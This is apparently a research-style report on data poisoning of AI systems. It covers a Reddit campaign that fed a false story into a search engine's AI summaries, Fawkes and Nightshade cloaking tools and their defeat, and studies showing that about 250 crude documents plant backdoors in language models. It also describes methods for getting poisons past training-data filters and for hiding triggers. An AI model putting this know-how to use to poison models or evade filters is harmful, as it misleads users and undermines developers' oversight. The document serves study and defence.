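One of its meeting places is r/poison, a community on the discussion site Reddit. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the community was created in January and had 46,000 followers by 19 August. Its members write false stories in the style of ordinary Reddit posts, hoping that AI developers will collect them. Posting a story requires a free account and takes a few minutes. The number of followers is a poor measure of how many people write posts, since many may only read them.

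The community's best-known success involved DuckDuckGo, a search engine that shows AI-written summaries above some of its results. Members posted a false and obviously absurd report that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, after a bite from the vice president. For a time, DuckDuckGo's summary repeated the claim to people who asked whether the president was dead. AdNews reports that the summary appears to have been corrected.

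This was a successful case of retrieval manipulation. Nothing in the case shows that anyone trained a model on the story, although AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" it. The search engine could have summarized the new posts without any retraining. The timing also points to retrieval. The posts described a supposed event on a particular day in June, and the summary was repeating it by mid-August at the latest, which would leave little time to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it.

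The distinction affects how to repair the damage, because a poisoned model may still output the false claim after the posts are gone, and the developer may have to retrain it.

The case does show that a small group that knows what people will search for can get a ridiculous story past an AI system. Few reliable pages state that a living president has not died of rabies, so this was another data void. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoners don't need much influence over a topic to affect what an AI system says about it. He also compared their work to companies' current attempts to get their brands into AI-generated answers. The comparison fits retrieval manipulation well, because both groups want a system to find their text and repeat it.

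Poisoning a model through r/poison would be harder, partly because its members work in public, so a developer can exclude the whole community by name. Developers would have more trouble finding copies on other websites and posts that members made elsewhere on Reddit without mentioning their purpose.

Reddit has left the community alone. A spokesperson, who called it r/poisonai, told AdNews that its content was "clearly satire" and so would not generally count as misleading under the site's rules. The spokesperson also said that recent measures had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Those measures look for coordinated fake behaviour, so they offer AI developers little protection from a joke that Reddit permits. A human reader can usually tell that a story about a vice president aged 205 is a joke, but a program that collects text for training may keep the story without the context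 that shows it is one.

### What the collections of incidents add

Famous cases give a biased picture, since journalists prefer a racist chatbot to a slightly worse malware detector. Two collections cover more ground.

The July 2026 version of MITRE's ATLAS contains 68 case studies, each of which lists the steps of an attack. MITRE lists the step "Poison Training Data" in three of the first 65. The last three case studies describe a hijacked model name, hidden instructions in emails and a leak of credentials, none of which involves training data.

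| Case study listing poisoned training data | Type | Effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Real incident | Tay reportedly repeated the attackers' language unprompted |
| VirusTotal | Real incident | Asserted, without a measurement |
| Expired web addresses | Researchers' exercise | None, because the researchers planted no poison |

In the exercise, researchers bought some expired domains from a dataset of web addresses. They counted the requests to those domains, which showed that people were still downloading the dataset. MITRE adds that as little as 0.01% of the data would be enough for a successful attack. The exercise is strong evidence that an outsider could get into such a dataset, but it doesn't show whether a criminal has done so.

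The catalogue therefore contains two real incidents of poisoning, both crude and one of them doubtful. ATLAS held 31 case studies in June 2025, when Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues counted the entries in nine collections of AI incidents for their paper *Position*. MITRE has since added 37, none of which concerns poisoned training data. Most of the recent ones involve chatbots and AI agents, and many describe how an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a tool that the system uses.

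The word "poison" appears in the descriptions of several of these cases without referring to training data, so counting every case that mentions it would greatly overestimate how often anyone has tampered with training data. In at least three case studies, researchers planted text in a store of documents or messages that an assistant searches before it answers, which is retrieval manipulation. In another, called PoisonGPT, researchers edited a language model's parameters directly so that it would name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then published the altered model under a name almost identical to the original's.

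However, ATLAS is a poor measure of how common attacks are, because MITRE selects cases that illustrate different techniques, and security researchers supply many of them. Of the last 26 case studies, 19 are exercises and seven are real incidents. MITRE also lists the discovery of a badly protected Clearview AI server as an incident, although a security researcher found it and nobody altered the company's data. The three poisoning cases don't include the employees who sabotaged labels at a partner company, or the false reports to Gmail, which fit the definition better than the VirusTotal files do.

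The second collection, by Grosse and colleagues, uses anonymous reports, so it can include events that never reached the press. It contains only 32 incidents, so the number of poisoning cases must be small. Many of the incidents happened because organizations had not followed established security and privacy practices. The researchers thought access control might help against direct attacks on AI, but they found little scientific work on what else organizations should do.

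This fits the main lesson of the mock attack on Microsoft that Anderson described. But good access control would not have stopped the attacks on Tay or Gmail, because their operators invited the public to contribute. It would not keep the Pravda network's articles out of a dataset of web pages either.

Grosse and colleagues also found that published reports of incidents include too little about the company and its AI system for anyone to investigate the attacker's motives. Almost every case of poisoning has this problem. Nobody knows who altered the malware on VirusTotal, what the Gmail spammers gained, or whether the operators of the Pravda network had language models in mind.

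Better records of poisoning attacks would require more than companies' willingness to report them. Bieringer and colleagues point out that outsiders can usually inspect the software that contains a conventional security flaw. To let outsiders confirm a poisoning attack, a company may have to share its training data or model, which it usually regards as trade secrets. The researchers also examined the standard form for reporting AI incidents proposed by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its 29 fields cover matters such as who suffered harm and how, but none records who attacked the system or what they were able to do.

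## Has anyone outside research used optimized poisons?

People outside research have used optimized poisons. Free programs that compute poisons for their users have been downloaded millions of times since 2020. The best-known ones come from the SAND Lab at the University of Chicago. Fawkes alters personal photos to mislead face-recognition systems, and Nightshade alters artworks to mislead image generators. There is no good evidence that these tools have damaged a model in everyday use.

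### Fawkes

Companies such as Clearview AI collect photos from the web and build systems that recognize the people in them. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for people who want to post photos without helping such a company identify them later, for example from a street camera. The user runs the program on each photo before posting it, and the program adds a pattern, called a cloak, that is too faint for most people to notice.

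Fawkes computes the cloak in much the same way as a feature-collision attack. It picks another person whose face has very different features from the user's. For each of the user's photos, x, it then searches for the cloak δ that minimizes:

> distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(t), while the visible change stays below a limit ρ

Here t is a photo of the other person, and Φ is a feature extractor. In the experiments, the program adjusted each cloak 1,000 times.

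Suppose, to simplify, that the extractor turns each face into a single number. Alice's real photos come out near 2, Bob's near 3 and the other person's near 9. The cloaks move Alice's posted photos to about 9, so the company's system learns to associate Alice with 9. When a street camera later captures Alice's real face, the extractor turns it into a number near 2, and the closest match is Bob.

Feature collision causes a mistake on one chosen image, while a cloak has to cause mistakes on every future photo of a person. But cloak users control much more of the data used to recognize them. If someone posted 50 cloaked photos and Clearview added them to the three billion it had reportedly collected, they would be about one in 60 million of its photos, but they might be the only ones it had of that person.

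Users don't know which extractor a company uses, so Fawkes relies on a surrogate extractor. Shan and colleagues found that cloaks transferred better when they first trained the surrogate to resist small changes to its input. They tested both kinds of cloak on three commercial services by uploading 50 cloaked photos of one of the researchers, then asking each service to identify 32 ordinary photos of the same person. The table shows how often the services failed.

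| Service | Cloaks from an ordinary surrogate | Cloaks from a resistant surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

Without cloaks, all three services recognized the researcher every time. But the test covered only one person, and in the trials with cloaks, every uploaded photo had one. In another experiment, recognition failed less than 39% of the time once more than 15% of a person's photos were uncloaked. Few people can keep the uncloaked share that low, because friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of them.

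Using the program takes no skill. The user selects some photos and presses a button, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*. The University of Chicago's computer science department reported nearly 100,000 downloads by 3 August 2020, and WordDisk's *Fawkes (image cloaking software)* lists more than 840,000 by May 2022.

### Why waiting defeats a cloak

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that tools like Fawkes give users a false sense of security. Once a company has copied a cloaked photo, the user can't change the cloak, but the company can keep the photo for years and train on it whenever a better method becomes available. The cloak therefore has to fool every future model the company might use.

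They tested this on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they cloaked all of one celebrity's training photos, and a system then tried to recognize that person in uncloaked photos. They did this for 20 celebrities. An older system failed on 8% of photos of unprotected people, and on 55% to 77% of photos of people protected by Fawkes or a similar tool, LowKey.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then considered a company that adapts to the tools. Anyone can run Fawkes, so the company can cloak a public collection of faces and train its extractor to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions of each face similar features. The system then recognized people who used cloaks as well as it recognized everyone else. The researchers also trained a detector on photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked.

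A company can also defeat Fawkes, without knowing it exists, by upgrading its model. The original version of Fawkes, downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, substantially raised the error of only one model in these tests, the surrogate it had used to compute the cloaks. An updated version released that month worked against several established models but failed against MagFace, published in March 2021, and against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had adapted to recognize faces.

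Updating the program doesn't protect photos that people have already posted. New cloaks alone could fool one model completely, but when half of a user's photos had old cloaks and half had new ones, the model's error rate was only 6%. Even one uncloaked photo greatly weakened the protection. In the example with Alice, a single uncloaked photo at 2 would give the system a correct match for the street camera's image. A company could also use only photos posted before cloaking tools existed, since a person's face changes slowly.

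These results don't directly contradict the 2020 tests, because the researchers used different models and set-ups. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also acknowledged that their curated photos may have made the company's task easier. A cloak might still work for a while against a company that rarely updates its system. But someone who relies on it may post photos they would otherwise have kept private, and the protection can disappear without them knowing.

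The Fawkes team does not seem to have published a direct reply. In their original paper, Shan and colleagues called the system a first step and wrote that they were "under no illusion" that it was future-proof. They expected cloaks to improve as face recognition did. The University of Chicago later described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the developers and Microsoft's system. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly argue that such a race can't protect old photos. A better cloak helps only with photos that nobody has collected yet, so it comes too late for most people.

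### Nightshade

The lab turned to art after Kim Van Deun, a Belgian illustrator, asked whether Fawkes could protect drawings. It couldn't, but Van Deun told the team about an online meeting of artists who were worried about image generators. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), an artist at the meeting, Karla Ortiz, asked for a tool that would make a generator produce bananas when someone typed in the artist's name. The lab released Glaze in March 2023 to stop generators from imitating an individual artist's style. Nightshade followed in early 2024 and was more aggressive, aiming to damage models whose developers train on artists' work without permission.

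An image generator learns from captioned pictures. Suppose an artist plans to post a painting of a car with the caption "car". Nightshade takes a picture of something unrelated, such as a cow, as its target. It then alters the painting, much as Fawkes alters a photo, so that the painting's features nearly match the cow's but a person still sees a car. A generator that trains on enough of these paintings learns to connect the word "car" with the features of cows.

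The surrogate is an openly available image generator. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that the poisons also worked on other generators.

They explained why a few artists might affect a model that trains on billions of images. Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed close to 20% of the training set, which no group of artists could supply. But a generator may learn a particular concept from only a few thousand images, so an attack on one concept competes with far fewer clean examples. In their tests, about 100 Nightshade images were enough to corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. Ordinary pictures with wrong captions worked too, but it took 500 to 1,000 of them. The damage also spread to related words.

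The figure of 100 comes from a research test. If a developer collected many more clean pictures of cars, it would presumably take many more poisoned ones to make its model fail. Artists also paint different things, and Nightshade images of cars do little to poison the concept of a castle.

People downloaded Nightshade more than 250,000 times in its first five days, as The Week's *Nightshade* reported, and more than two million times by March 2025. Chicago magazine reported more than five million downloads of Glaze.

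### LightShed

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that detects and removes these poisons. It exploits the same weakness that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had found in Fawkes. The protection tools are public, so a developer can run them on its own pictures to make as many pairs of clean and poisoned images as it wants.

LightShed learns from these pairs what the added pattern looks like. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then builds an output from the compressed version. The network is trained to ignore the subject of the picture and reproduce only the added pattern. LightShed then calculates the entropy of this output, a measure of how much information it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold,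 LightShed flags the image as poisoned and subtracts the reproduced pattern from it.

In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. If it performed equally well on images from the web, two in every 10,000 Nightshade images would go undetected. For 100 of them to reach the training set, artists would have to publish about 500,000 Nightshade images of the same concept. Resizing, compression and new versions of Nightshade could all make LightShed less accurate, but its accuracy would have to fall a lot before artists had a realistic chance of poisoning a model.

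Keeping the tools secret might not have protected them either. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) presents an attack that needs no pairs of clean and poisoned images. The attacker has a general-purpose image model redraw the protected picture without the noise.

The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, said LightShed was meant to warn creative workers about the tools' weaknesses. The team shares the code only on request, for research. But a developer with the same expertise could build something similar.

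### Does detection count as a defeat?

Shan and colleagues addressed this kind of work in the Nightshade paper, before LightShed existed. They argued that if AI companies learn to detect and discard Nightshade images, the poison acts as a "do-not-train" filter. On this view, Nightshade can succeed without damaging a model, because the artist wanted to keep the work out of the training set and the company has removed it.

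The argument is sound if companies discard the images they detect. But LightShed also cleans the images, so a company can still train on them. Cleaning takes computing time, and a company with billions of other pictures might not bother. But the artists with the most to lose are popular ones whose style the company's customers want, and the company would have more reason to clean their work.

The lab also updates its tools. The University of Chicago's *Glaze* website still offers the program for download and lists changes in version 2.1 "to resist a new attack", though that update came before LightShed. As with Fawkes, an update can protect new pictures but not ones that somebody has already collected.

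### Has any model in use been affected?

There appears to be no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that Fawkes, Glaze or Nightshade has damaged a deployed model. The closest evidence is the 2020 test of Fawkes on commercial services, but the researchers supplied the training photos themselves. Chicago magazine's long, sympathetic profile of the lab names no commercial generator that Nightshade has harmed.

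LightShed gives a combined total of more than 8.8 million downloads for Glaze and Nightshade, but that doesn't show how many people use them, because some people download a program and never use it, and others download every new version. Nobody has published a count of the poisoned pictures online, or of how many any developer has collected and kept after filtering.

A small effect would be hard to prove. Wright (2026), in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, reports on a study of diffusion models, the type of image generator Nightshade targets. The researchers found it impossible to draw a direct causal link between a particular artwork and a model's output. An artist who sees a distorted car therefore can't show that their painting caused it.

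A large effect would be much easier to notice. If a popular generator started drawing cows when people asked for cars, its users would post the results within hours. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence that Nightshade has not ruined any common concept in a major public generator. It is weaker evidence about obscure concepts, which take fewer poisoned images to corrupt and which fewer users ask for. A developer could also have found the damage in its own tests and repaired the model before release, without telling anyone.

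### What it takes to package a method

Fawkes and Nightshade weaken the argument that attackers will stick to crude methods because computing a poison takes rare expertise. Only the people who write the program need that expertise. An illustrator can run Nightshade without knowing that it uses a surrogate model and an optimization algorithm. This fits the view of Konstantin Berlin of Sophos that building the tool is the expensive part.

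Researchers built these tools and gave them away. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work on Fawkes. Criminals would have to pay for development themselves, adapt something researchers had published, or buy a tool from someone who had done either. Whether they would depends on how much money a poison could make them, and the popularity of free tools among artists is poor evidence of that.

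Packaging a method as a program also makes it easier to defeat. Everyone who uses the same version of Nightshade produces the same kind of pattern, so a developer can learn to recognize millions of users' poisons by studying one program. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested that adding secret randomness for each user might prevent this, but noted that nobody had worked out how to do it. Even then, a company could defeat the tool by waiting for better models.

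### Artists, privacy-seekers and criminals

Not all poisoners have criminal motives, as Wilkowski (2026) also notes in *AI poisoning*. Artists who use Nightshade want companies to ask permission or leave their work alone. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch because someone keeps stealing it from the office fridge. A deterrent works best when its target knows about it, so the lab could publish its method, talk to journalists and tell AI companies about Nightshade in advance. Wilkowski doubts that poisoning is real resistance to the exploitation of artists' work, but to deter companies, it only has to convince them that using unauthorized images is more trouble than it's worth.

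People who use Fawkes have more reason for secrecy. They can be open about the program's existence, but they don't want anyone to pick out their cloaked photos. Shan and colleagues designed the cloaks to mislead a company quietly, because obvious damage might prompt it to look for a remedy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warned that the police might take an interest in people whose photos turned out to have cloaks.

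A criminal usually needs more secrecy and a more definite result than an artist, who can be satisfied if a company avoids their pictures. Someone who poisons a malware detector gains nothing from warning its developer, and needs the detector to miss a particular file at a particular time. Criminals would therefore have little use for a poison that only deters, and good reason to keep their tools private.

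The failures of Fawkes and Nightshade are therefore an imperfect guide to how well a criminal's poison would work. Researchers could build the retrained face-recognition system and LightShed because they could run the attacker's program. A defender facing a private tool might have no examples to learn from, or might not know to look for poison at all. But the criminal would still have to find a poison that survived general-purpose cleaning and worked on whatever model the victim trained next.

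## How much does optimization add to a poison's effect?

An attacker has no reason to compute a poison if wrong labels or repeated text would work as well. To measure what the computing adds, researchers have to try crude and optimized poisons on the same model, with the same data and poisoning rate. Few have done this. Comparing results from separate papers is risky, because an attack's success can depend heavily on the test settings, as Schwarzschild and colleagues showed in their 2021 benchmark, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*

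### A shortcut against linear classifiers

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker has to solve the full two-level problem to damage a linear classifier, which separates classes with a straight boundary. They compared three ways of making mislabelled poisons: the gradient attack that Biggio and others had developed, flipping the labels of randomly chosen examples, and a new shortcut called BetaPoisoning, which ignores the model.

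With the shortcut, the attacker chooses a class and looks for the point x where examples of that class are most crowded together. The measure of crowding is:

> P(x) = the average of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / h)

Here the xᵢ are the attacker's own examples of the class, and h is the average distance between pairs of them. Each term is close to 1 when x is near xᵢ and close to 0 when x is far from it. The resulting point is a typical member of the class, and the attacker gives it the label of a different class, much as the crude attacker does in the nearest-mean example.

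The researchers tested support vector machines and logistic regression, another linear classifier, on pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of photo classes. They used 400 training images for each pair of digits and 300 for each pair of photo classes. As they added more poison, accuracy fell steadily. The shortcut did about as much damage as the full calculation, and sometimes more when the classifier was free to follow individual training examples closely. It was also much faster. These are the times needed to make enough poisons for 20% of the training set, at one of the two settings they tried:

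| Classifier and images | Full calculation | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits 4 and 0 | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Support vector machine, frogs and ships | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 4.7 hours | 9 seconds |

The shortcut still optimizes the poison, but it follows the gradient of the crowding measure instead of the model's error, which takes less computation. The experiment shows that the heavier calculation was unnecessary here, but not that random label flips work equally well. Cinà and colleagues expected random flips to be weaker, because a randomly chosen example may lie far from the crowd.

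The result also weakens the complaint that optimized poisons require too much knowledge. An attacker using the shortcut needs a sample of similar data, but not the victim's training set or model. They still need control over the labels, and a poisoning rate of 20% is more than most outsiders could expect to reach. The researchers did not test whether a filter would remove the poisons.

### False labels and computed updates in federated learning

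In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data, and a server averages the updates they send. Google uses this method to train word prediction in its Gboard keyboard.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared two attacks meant to lower the shared model's accuracy. In the crude one, the attacker puts mislabelled data on some devices, which then train as usual. In the more sophisticated one, the attacker breaks into the devices and uses gradients to compute a harmful update. The second attack changes the update instead of the training data, so it isn't strictly data poisoning, and the comparison is imperfect.

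"Back to the Drawing Board" estimates that an attacker could put false data on at most about 0.1% of devices and could break into only about 0.01%. Earlier attack papers had assumed that attackers controlled up to 25%. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

The table shows the shared model's accuracy when the server simply averaged the updates.

| Task | No attack | False labels on 0.1% of devices | Computed updates from 0.01% of devices |
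|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These are rough estimates. The simulations had 1,000 devices for the photos and 5,000 for the shopping records, and 0.01% of either number is less than one device. The paper's figures for a third task, recognizing handwritten characters, are inconsistent. The introduction reports a loss of 2 percentage points for false labels and 10 for computed updates, but a later section reports about 5 and 2, respectively.

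In the table, the computed updates did more damage from a tenth as many devices. This advantage came mainly from breaking into the devices, and the gradients may have added little. An attacker who controls a device can multiply its update by an enormous number, and one such update is enough to ruin the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore treated all attacks of this type as equivalent when the server had no defence.

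Once the server shrank any update above a set size, neither kind of attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point at the shares of compromised devices the researchers considered realistic. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also worked well against false labels.

More computation didn't reliably make the false labels more damaging either. In one version of the attack, the attacker trained a surrogate model and gave each example the label to which the surrogate assigned the lowest probability. In another, the attacker swapped labels by a fixed rule. The more damaging version varied by dataset, and the surrogate helped less when its architecture differed from the real model's. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment with back-gradient optimization, in which the attackers computed poisons for about ten days for part of a digit-recognition task, and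 the poisons had little effect.

Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which has an interest in showing that federated learning is safe, and their estimates of what is realistic rest partly on discussions among experts. But they also argued, independently of those estimates, that anyone who controls many phones can earn more by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud than by making a keyboard's suggestions slightly worse.

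Their conclusions cover only attacks on overall accuracy. They noted that simple label flipping could plant a backdoor in a federated model even when the server used advanced defences.

### Crude backdoors that already work

The attacker's goal made a similar difference in Khan and Abusaqer's small study of crude poisons, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026). They trained three common types of classifier on 8,000 small images of either handwritten digits or clothing, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the images.

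Random wrong labels did limited damage. Even with 20% of labels wrong, the largest drop in accuracy was 7 percentage points, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point.

For the backdoor, Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square in the corner of some images and gave them all the same false label. With 5% of the images poisoned, the trigger worked on 97% to 100% of test images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 points. An optimized trigger could hardly have raised that success rate. It might have worked with fewer poisoned images or been harder to see, but the researchers did not test optimized triggers or lower poisoning rates.

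### Cheap access to training data

Optimization is most useful to an attacker who can place only a few examples, so its value depends partly on what each example costs. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined this cost for ten widely used datasets. The exercise with expired web addresses in MITRE's catalogue is based on this work.

Besides the expired domains, the researchers found a weakness in datasets copied at predictable times from sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. A malicious edit enters the dataset if it lasts until the copy is made, even if a moderator removes it soon afterwards. The researchers calculated that expired domains costing about $60 would have given them control of 0.01% of a large image dataset, which would be 40,000 pictures in a dataset of 400 million.

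An attacker with 40,000 pictures may not need to optimize them, since 1,000 pictures with wrong captions were enough to corrupt a concept in Nightshade's tests. But the attacker can buy only the domains that are for sale, and these may host few pictures of the right subject.

This work shows how cheaply an attacker could get material into a dataset, but not the material's effect on a model. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. They also supplied a fix that lets the most popular download program check whether content has changed, and suggested ways to make the timing of copies less useful to attackers. The $60 estimate may therefore be too low for datasets that have adopted these defences.

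Crude text can also affect a model when it makes up a tiny share of the data. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the text in a standard training collection with readable medical misinformation that nobody had optimized against a model. Models trained on the result were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as unpoisoned models on common medical tests.

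The 0.001% is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. The false material presumably made up a much larger share of the text about the chosen topics. A false claim about a popular topic would have to compete with a larger number of accurate pages. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often build on language models that others have shared. Such an attack could therefore also reach people who never trained on the false text.

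### The same 250 documents for small and large models

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack on a language model as a percentage of its training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed percentage would have to supply more documents to poison a larger model.

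Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which earlier research had found to be a good use of computing power. The rest were smaller models trained on half or twice that amount.

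Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and trained each combination three times. They then used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, to check whether the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish.

With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked on models of every size. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, when a rise of 50 was already enough to make the text noticeably worse. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

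| Model | Training text | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The attack poisoned the larger model with 250 documents, without any optimization. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length, or 260 million tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A curve they fitted to similar tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo implies that this hundredfold increase would require only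 about five more poisoned examples, but they warned that other curves could fit the data about as well.

One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example. Another is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model little evidence against what the poisoned documents taught it. If the second reason is right, the result may not apply to false claims about real subjects, because accurate pages about those subjects would weaken the poison's effect.

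The experiment has other limits. The researchers chose printing gibberish and switching to German because they could measure these behaviours during training, but both are mostly harmless. A more complex behaviour might require more poisoned examples. The largest model was small by current standards. The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed pages that were half gibberish.

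The study did not test optimized documents either. It shows that 250 crude documents were enough and 100 were not, but not whether 100 optimized ones would have worked.

### What later training does to a backdoor

After a language model's first round of training, and before its release, developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This additional training can weaken a backdoor.

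Training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues then imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples reduced the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero.

But that training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor might not include the right examples. The researchers did not test the gibberish backdoor this way, and they acknowledged that none of their experiments showed an attack surviving realistic later training.

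Other evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived, but those meant to unlock harmful answers mostly did not. In other experiments, backdoors lasted longer in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after the first round of training. The figure of 250 documents is therefore good evidence of how little poison a model needs to learn a backdoor, but much weaker evidence of how many documents would affect a chatbot after release.

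### Getting past a filter

A defender can remove unusual examples before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five automatic filters that do this. Some removed examples that lay too far from the average of their class or from their nearest neighbours. Another trained a model on all the data, then removed the examples that the model fitted worst. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

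None of the existing attacks the researchers tried got past these filters. Many of those attacks were optimized, but against an undefended model, so optimizing a poison is not enough if the attacker ignores the filter. The filters could also catch crude wrong labels, because a mislabelled example tends to lie far from the rest of its supposed class.

Koh and colleagues designed new attacks that placed poisons close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal to filters that search for isolated points. They also added the other filters' limits to the optimization problem as constraints, to restrict it to poisons that should pass. Grouping the poisons need not weaken the attack. The researchers proved that, for common linear classifiers with two classes and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, copies of just two different poisons can be as effective as any larger number of different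 poisons. An attacker can add a little noise to the copies if the defender removes exact duplicates.

In their fastest attack, they avoided most of the two-level problem by first choosing a bad model, θ*, and then looking for poisons that would make training produce it. Training settles where the gradients from all the examples balance. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, the condition is:

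> g(clean data, θ*) + ε · g(poisons, θ*) = 0

Here g is the average gradient of the error, and ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Once the attacker has fixed θ*, the first term is constant, so they only need poisons that cancel it. On emails from the energy company Enron, this attack raised a spam filter's error to 17% in 27 seconds. A more conventional gradient attack took almost five hours to reach the same error.

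Poisons equal in number to 3% of the clean examples raised the spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, despite the filters on the training data, and raised a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. An older gradient attack, which the researchers adjusted to respect some of the filters' limits, could not push the spam classifier's error above 10%.

The attacks raised the error on photos of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but barely affected a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Earlier work had proved that no attack could do much damage to the digit classifier at such low poisoning rates if the defender used two of the filters together. Good filters can therefore stop even an optimal poison when the classes are easy to separate.

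The researchers also gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They acknowledged that a real attacker might not have all of this, but wanted to know whether the defences would hold against one who did. The spam poisons were only lists of word counts, which might not match any sentence a person would write. A poison could therefore pass an automatic filter and still look like nonsense to a human.

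Optimization can help hide a poison in other ways. According to Souly and colleagues, Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) used gradients to teach a language model a response to a particular prompt without including either the prompt or the response in the training text. A developer who searched the data for the prompt would find nothing. Repeated false text can't provide this advantage.

### Few poisons and correct labels

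In the Nightshade tests, optimization reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of five to ten. An attacker who can post thousands of pages for free may not need to optimize, because they can post more instead. But if each example requires hijacking another account, or if a sudden rise in volume would alert the victim, using a tenth as many could decide whether the attack succeeds.

Optimization matters even more when somebody else controls the labels. To make a classifier mistake one photo of a fish for a dog, a crude attacker would add the photo to the training data with the label "dog", but whoever labels the data will correct the label. Ordinary photos of dogs with correct labels won't cause the mistake. Researchers designed feature collision and gradient matching for this situation, and these methods have no obvious crude substitute.

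Causing general damage doesn't always require control of the labels, because junk mail full of business words can harm a spam filter even when it is correctly labeled as spam. Label control is also less of an obstacle in the first round of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next word, so whoever writes a document supplies both the input and the output the model learns from it. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study contained both the trigger and the gibberish that should follow it, which is one reason such a simple poison could work.

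The table combines these results with the earlier experiments on feature collision, gradient matching and Nightshade.

| Condition | Simple poisons | What optimization adds |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker wants a backdoor and controls the labels or writes whole documents | Suffice in tests without filters, with 5% of a small image set or 250 documents | Little extra success, but possibly fewer or better hidden poisons |
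| The attacker spreads false text on a narrow topic | Suffice in tests where the text reaches the training data | Not compared |
| The attacker wants general damage to a linear classifier and controls many labels | Random wrong labels usually cost a few points of accuracy | Possibly more damage, and a cheap shortcut can match the full calculation |
| The attacker wants general damage to a federated model and controls few devices | Fail against simple limits on data or updates | Almost nothing once the server limits the size of updates |
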